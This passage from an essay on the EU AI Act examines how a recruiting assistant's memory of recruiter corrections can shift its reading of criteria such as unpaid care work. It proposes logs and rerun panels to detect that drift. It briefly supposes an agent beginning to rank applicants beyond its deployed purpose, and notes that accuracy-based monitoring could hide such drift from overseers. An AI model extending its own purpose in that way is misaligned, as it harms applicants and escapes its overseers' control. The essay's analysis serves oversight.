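The stored corrections probably count as a change to the system, although the provider could argue that they are ordinary inputs and that the assistant works exactly as designed. The Commission's guidelines describe adaptiveness as giving different results for the same inputs, as has happened here. Schnurr lists new data sources and revised system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) among the changes that can alter a system's risks. He does not mention memory, but a stored correction that the model reads before assessing a CV works much like an extra line in its prompt.

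It is less clear who made the change. The employer's recruiters wrote the corrections, but the provider designed the memory. If the change were substantial and the employer counted as having made it, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system just by correcting the system's mistakes. It seems more reasonable to attribute the change to the original provider, which decided that corrections should have a lasting effect.

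Whether the provider pre-determined the change depends on the change plan. Learning from users' feedback can count as a pre-determined change, but only within assessed limits. A plan that reads only "the assistant learns recruiters' preferences" describes how the assistant changes but sets no limits. A better plan would list the criteria that users' corrections may influence and state how many test results may change. For example, it could allow corrections to affect what counts as equivalent experience, but not whether a professional licence is necessary.

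**Does it affect compliance?** The new interpretation could help women, who do more unpaid care work than men, and so narrow a gap between groups. It could also rank less qualified bookkeepers higher. Either effect could matter under the Act, which does not clearly exclude improvements. Compliance also depends on the documentation. If it defines relevant experience as paid work in a similar job, it is now wrong. If it only repeats the words "relevant experience", it is still literally true, but an inspector could not learn about the change from it.

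An Article 12 log would not directly show a change in how the assistant interprets its instructions. A good log would contain the recruiters' corrections, the state of the memory and every applicant's result. An auditor might notice that the assistant shortlisted 4 of 40 applicants with care experience in January and 19 of 40 in June. But these are different people, and the June applicants may have been better qualified. The log would not contain a January CV assessed again in June, which would allow a direct comparison.

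### Whether existing rules are enough

The case for relying on existing rules is that they are broad. The definition of a substantial modification covers unplanned changes whatever their technical cause. Providers must monitor each system throughout its lifetime, and Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a system's operation, intervene and override its results. A provider that discovered the new treatment of care work would therefore have to assess it even without a special rule on interpretation.

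This argument depends on someone discovering the change, which the usual measures could hide. Bodigutla and colleagues score each procedure by the share of recruiters' decisions that it predicts correctly. If the provider monitored its assistant with the same measure, the score would rise as the assistant adopted the recruiters' view of care work. Recruiters would also override it less often. Both figures would look like an improvement, and the people responsible for oversight would be the same people whose corrections had caused the change.

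The opposing argument is that there is nothing to compare the June assistant with. The conformity assessment may have recorded the instruction and an accuracy of 92%, but not whether care work counts. Article 12 also doesn't list any minimum log contents for a hiring tool. A provider could have all the usual documents and still be unable to show that the interpretation had changed.

This argument goes too far in one respect, because the existing rules probably do cover the change. The assistant must have interpreted its instructions in some particular way when the provider tested it on CVs before release. If the provider kept the result for each CV, those results show that interpretation, even though nobody wrote it down as a rule. Article 12 also requires the system to be able to record events that help identify a possible substantial modification, and a different result for an unchanged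 CV is arguably such an event. However, the rules do not ensure that anyone will have the evidence to detect the change.

### When a complete log does not support a finding

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, the July 2026 report that separates the logging duty from evidence of human oversight, explains what a log may lack. It considers yes-or-no findings about particular events, and holds that a record can support such a finding only if it contains two things:

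- a label that connects an event to the relevant legal category, such as "protected data" or "person with authority to intervene";
- the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from or whether someone's authority was valid at the time.

In the report's main example, one AI agent reads confidential documents about a business deal and another sends a message to the company's share traders. Each agent has permission to do this. It would be a breach if the message contained information from the documents, but a list of permitted actions would not show this, even if nobody had tampered with it.

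The same problem arises when an authority asks whether a recruiter could have stopped the assistant from counting care work for a particular applicant. A log entry may show that the recruiter approved the shortlist. Answering the question would also require a record that a stored correction had changed a selection criterion, that the assistant applied it to the applicant, and that the recruiter could see this and had time to intervene.

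These links are easy to lose in the assistant's memory. The report acknowledges that its approach does not capture summaries that erase where information came from. If the assistant condensed forty corrections into the note "values non-traditional experience", nobody could trace the note to the recruiters who prompted it. The assistant's memory should therefore keep the original corrections alongside any summary, with identifiers that link them. The event memory in Bodigutla and colleagues' experiment similarly adds new events without deleting old ones.

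The report claims only that labels and relations are necessary, and a record that has both may still be false or incomplete. The report also describes a planned experiment in which three groups of experts would answer the same questions, each group using a different log: a plain log, a log with the origin of information, or a log with both origin and legal labels. If the group with the plain log did as well on questions about relations as the group with both origin and legal labels, the theory would be wrong or trivial. The July version contains no results.

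The theory does not cover fairness and non-discrimination, because they concern many decisions together. Better log entries alone will not show whether the assistant's general view of care work has changed, because that too depends on many decisions.

### Systems that nobody assessed

The provider of the recruiting assistant at least had to carry out a conformity assessment. Schnurr describes a company that instead gives all its employees a general-purpose AI assistant. HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some also use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the company the provider of a high-risk system. The company would clearly be such a provider if it built a dedicated tool on the same assistant to filter and rank CVs.

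Nobody has assessed the general assistant for a defined purpose, so it has no baseline. If it began to mention care work under "experience" in its summaries, there would be no official record of how it had treated care work before. The rules on substantial modification depend on comparing a system with its initial assessment, so Schnurr concludes that they do not apply to general-purpose systems in the same way.

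An agent that can plan and use tools might start ranking applicants when asked to fill a vacancy quickly, even though nobody deployed it for that. Article 25(1)(c) makes a company the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Schnurr considers this rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

He wants guidance on who is responsible in such cases, and on assistants that staff gradually come to use for high-risk tasks. He also warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers. Without waiting for this guidance, an employer could test the assistant on a set of CVs when HR staff first use it and save the results as a record. The employer could compare later behaviour with these results, though they would not be an assessed baseline in law.

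### Rerunning a fixed panel of cases

A provider can detect changes of interpretation by giving the system the same cases again and again. For the recruiting assistant, the method has four steps:

1. Before release, choose 200 past applications at random, run them through the assistant and save each result with the CV and the job description.
2. After every update, run the same 200 cases again. The assistant may read its memory but must not store anything from the test, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. Otherwise the test itself could change later decisions.
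3. Compare each result with the assessed baseline and with the previous run. Log every reversal, meaning a case that moves onto or off the shortlist.
4. Look for the cause by rerunning the reversed cases without particular memories.

Since every stored correction is an update, the provider would need to choose a practical interval, such as once a week or after every 50 corrections.

Six reversals in 200 cases is 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. If the panel represents the employer's applicants, the new interpretation would change the result for about 70 to 320 of every 5,000 people. Even with no reversals, the interval would extend to about 1.9%, so finding none would not prove that nothing has changed.

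Because a language model's answers can vary by chance, the provider should first run the panel several times without any update and record how many results change.

The direction of the reversals helps as well. If chance made moves onto and off the shortlist equally likely, all six would go the same way only about once in 32 panels. An entry in the log might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
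| --- | --- |
| Run | 30 June 2028, 200 cases, memory in read-only mode |
| Unchanged since the assessed baseline | Parameters, instruction and stated purpose |
| Changed | Memory now contains 312 corrections (assessed baseline: none) |
| Reversals | 6 since the baseline, all onto the shortlist; 1 since the previous run |
| Common feature | All six applicants have unpaid care experience |
| Test without memory | Without corrections 88 and 141, all six return to their January result |
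| Decision | Open. The assistant may not use these two corrections for bookkeeping jobs until the review is complete. |

The test without memory gives the best evidence of the cause. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly compares paired runs to measure how a memory affects an agent's next action and the later consequences. As with any replay, the provider should test corrections both individually and in combination.

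Saving the intermediate results also helps. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* separates scoring from the earlier step of extracting information from a CV. The assistant might have started to extract care work as a job, or it might always have extracted it but only recently begun to give it points. The first change would require checking how the assistant reads CVs, and the second would require checking how it scores them.

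### What a panel misses

A random panel can miss rare cases. If care work decides the result for one applicant in 200, a panel of 200 has about a 37% chance of containing no such applicant. The provider could add 20 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one CV in each pair includes two years of care work. These pairs would reveal the new interpretation much more reliably, but the provider should report them separately because they do not show how many real applicants the change affects.

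Someone also has to think of care work before they can make such pairs. Recruiters' corrections are a good source of ideas because each one shows where a person and the assistant disagreed.

The log should include changes in scores as well as reversals, because an applicant's score might rise from 30 to 60 without reaching a cut-off of 67. A score might also stay the same when the assistant's reasons for it change. For example, if the assistant stopped penalising a gap but began to penalise a career change, an applicant with both could get the same score.

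Testing with a panel of CVs covers only part of what a recruiting assistant does. If the assistant also searches for candidates and suggests whom to contact, its memory can affect who appears in the search results. The provider would need separate tests for this, with a fixed set of profiles and search requests.

Having many separate memories can also be a problem. If each of 30 recruiters has one, a weekly panel requires 6,000 assessments. Testing only one memory would require fewer assessments but could miss the most serious difference, which is that two applicants for the same job face different standards because different recruiters handle their applications.

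### Deciding whether the new interpretation is an error

A panel shows that the assistant treats care work differently, but people have to decide whether it should. Caring for a parent is plausibly relevant to a job as a care assistant and much less so to bookkeeping. The recruiters who made the corrections can explain their reasons, but they should not make the final decision alone, because the review has to examine their preferences.

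The employer is best placed to decide what a job requires, within the limits of equality law. The provider should decide whether the new interpretation stays within the assessed change plan and whether the system still complies with the AI Act. If either rejects the new interpretation, the assistant should not use it. Before the employer and provider decide, two people who know the job could review the reversed cases without knowing which results came from January and which from June. If the reviewers disagree, the instruction is probably too vague.

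If the employer and the provider accept the new interpretation, they should write it into the instruction, for example "for care-assistant jobs, count unpaid care work as experience". Recruiters can then see the rule, and it has a date and a version number. The provider still has to check the new wording against the change plan. If the employer and the provider reject the interpretation, the provider should remove or restrict the corrections that caused it and run the panel again.

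Either way, the employer should reassess everyone who applied for a vacancy that was open during the change, so that all of them face the same standard. The provider should mark accepted reversals in the log but keep the January results as the baseline until a new conformity assessment replaces them.
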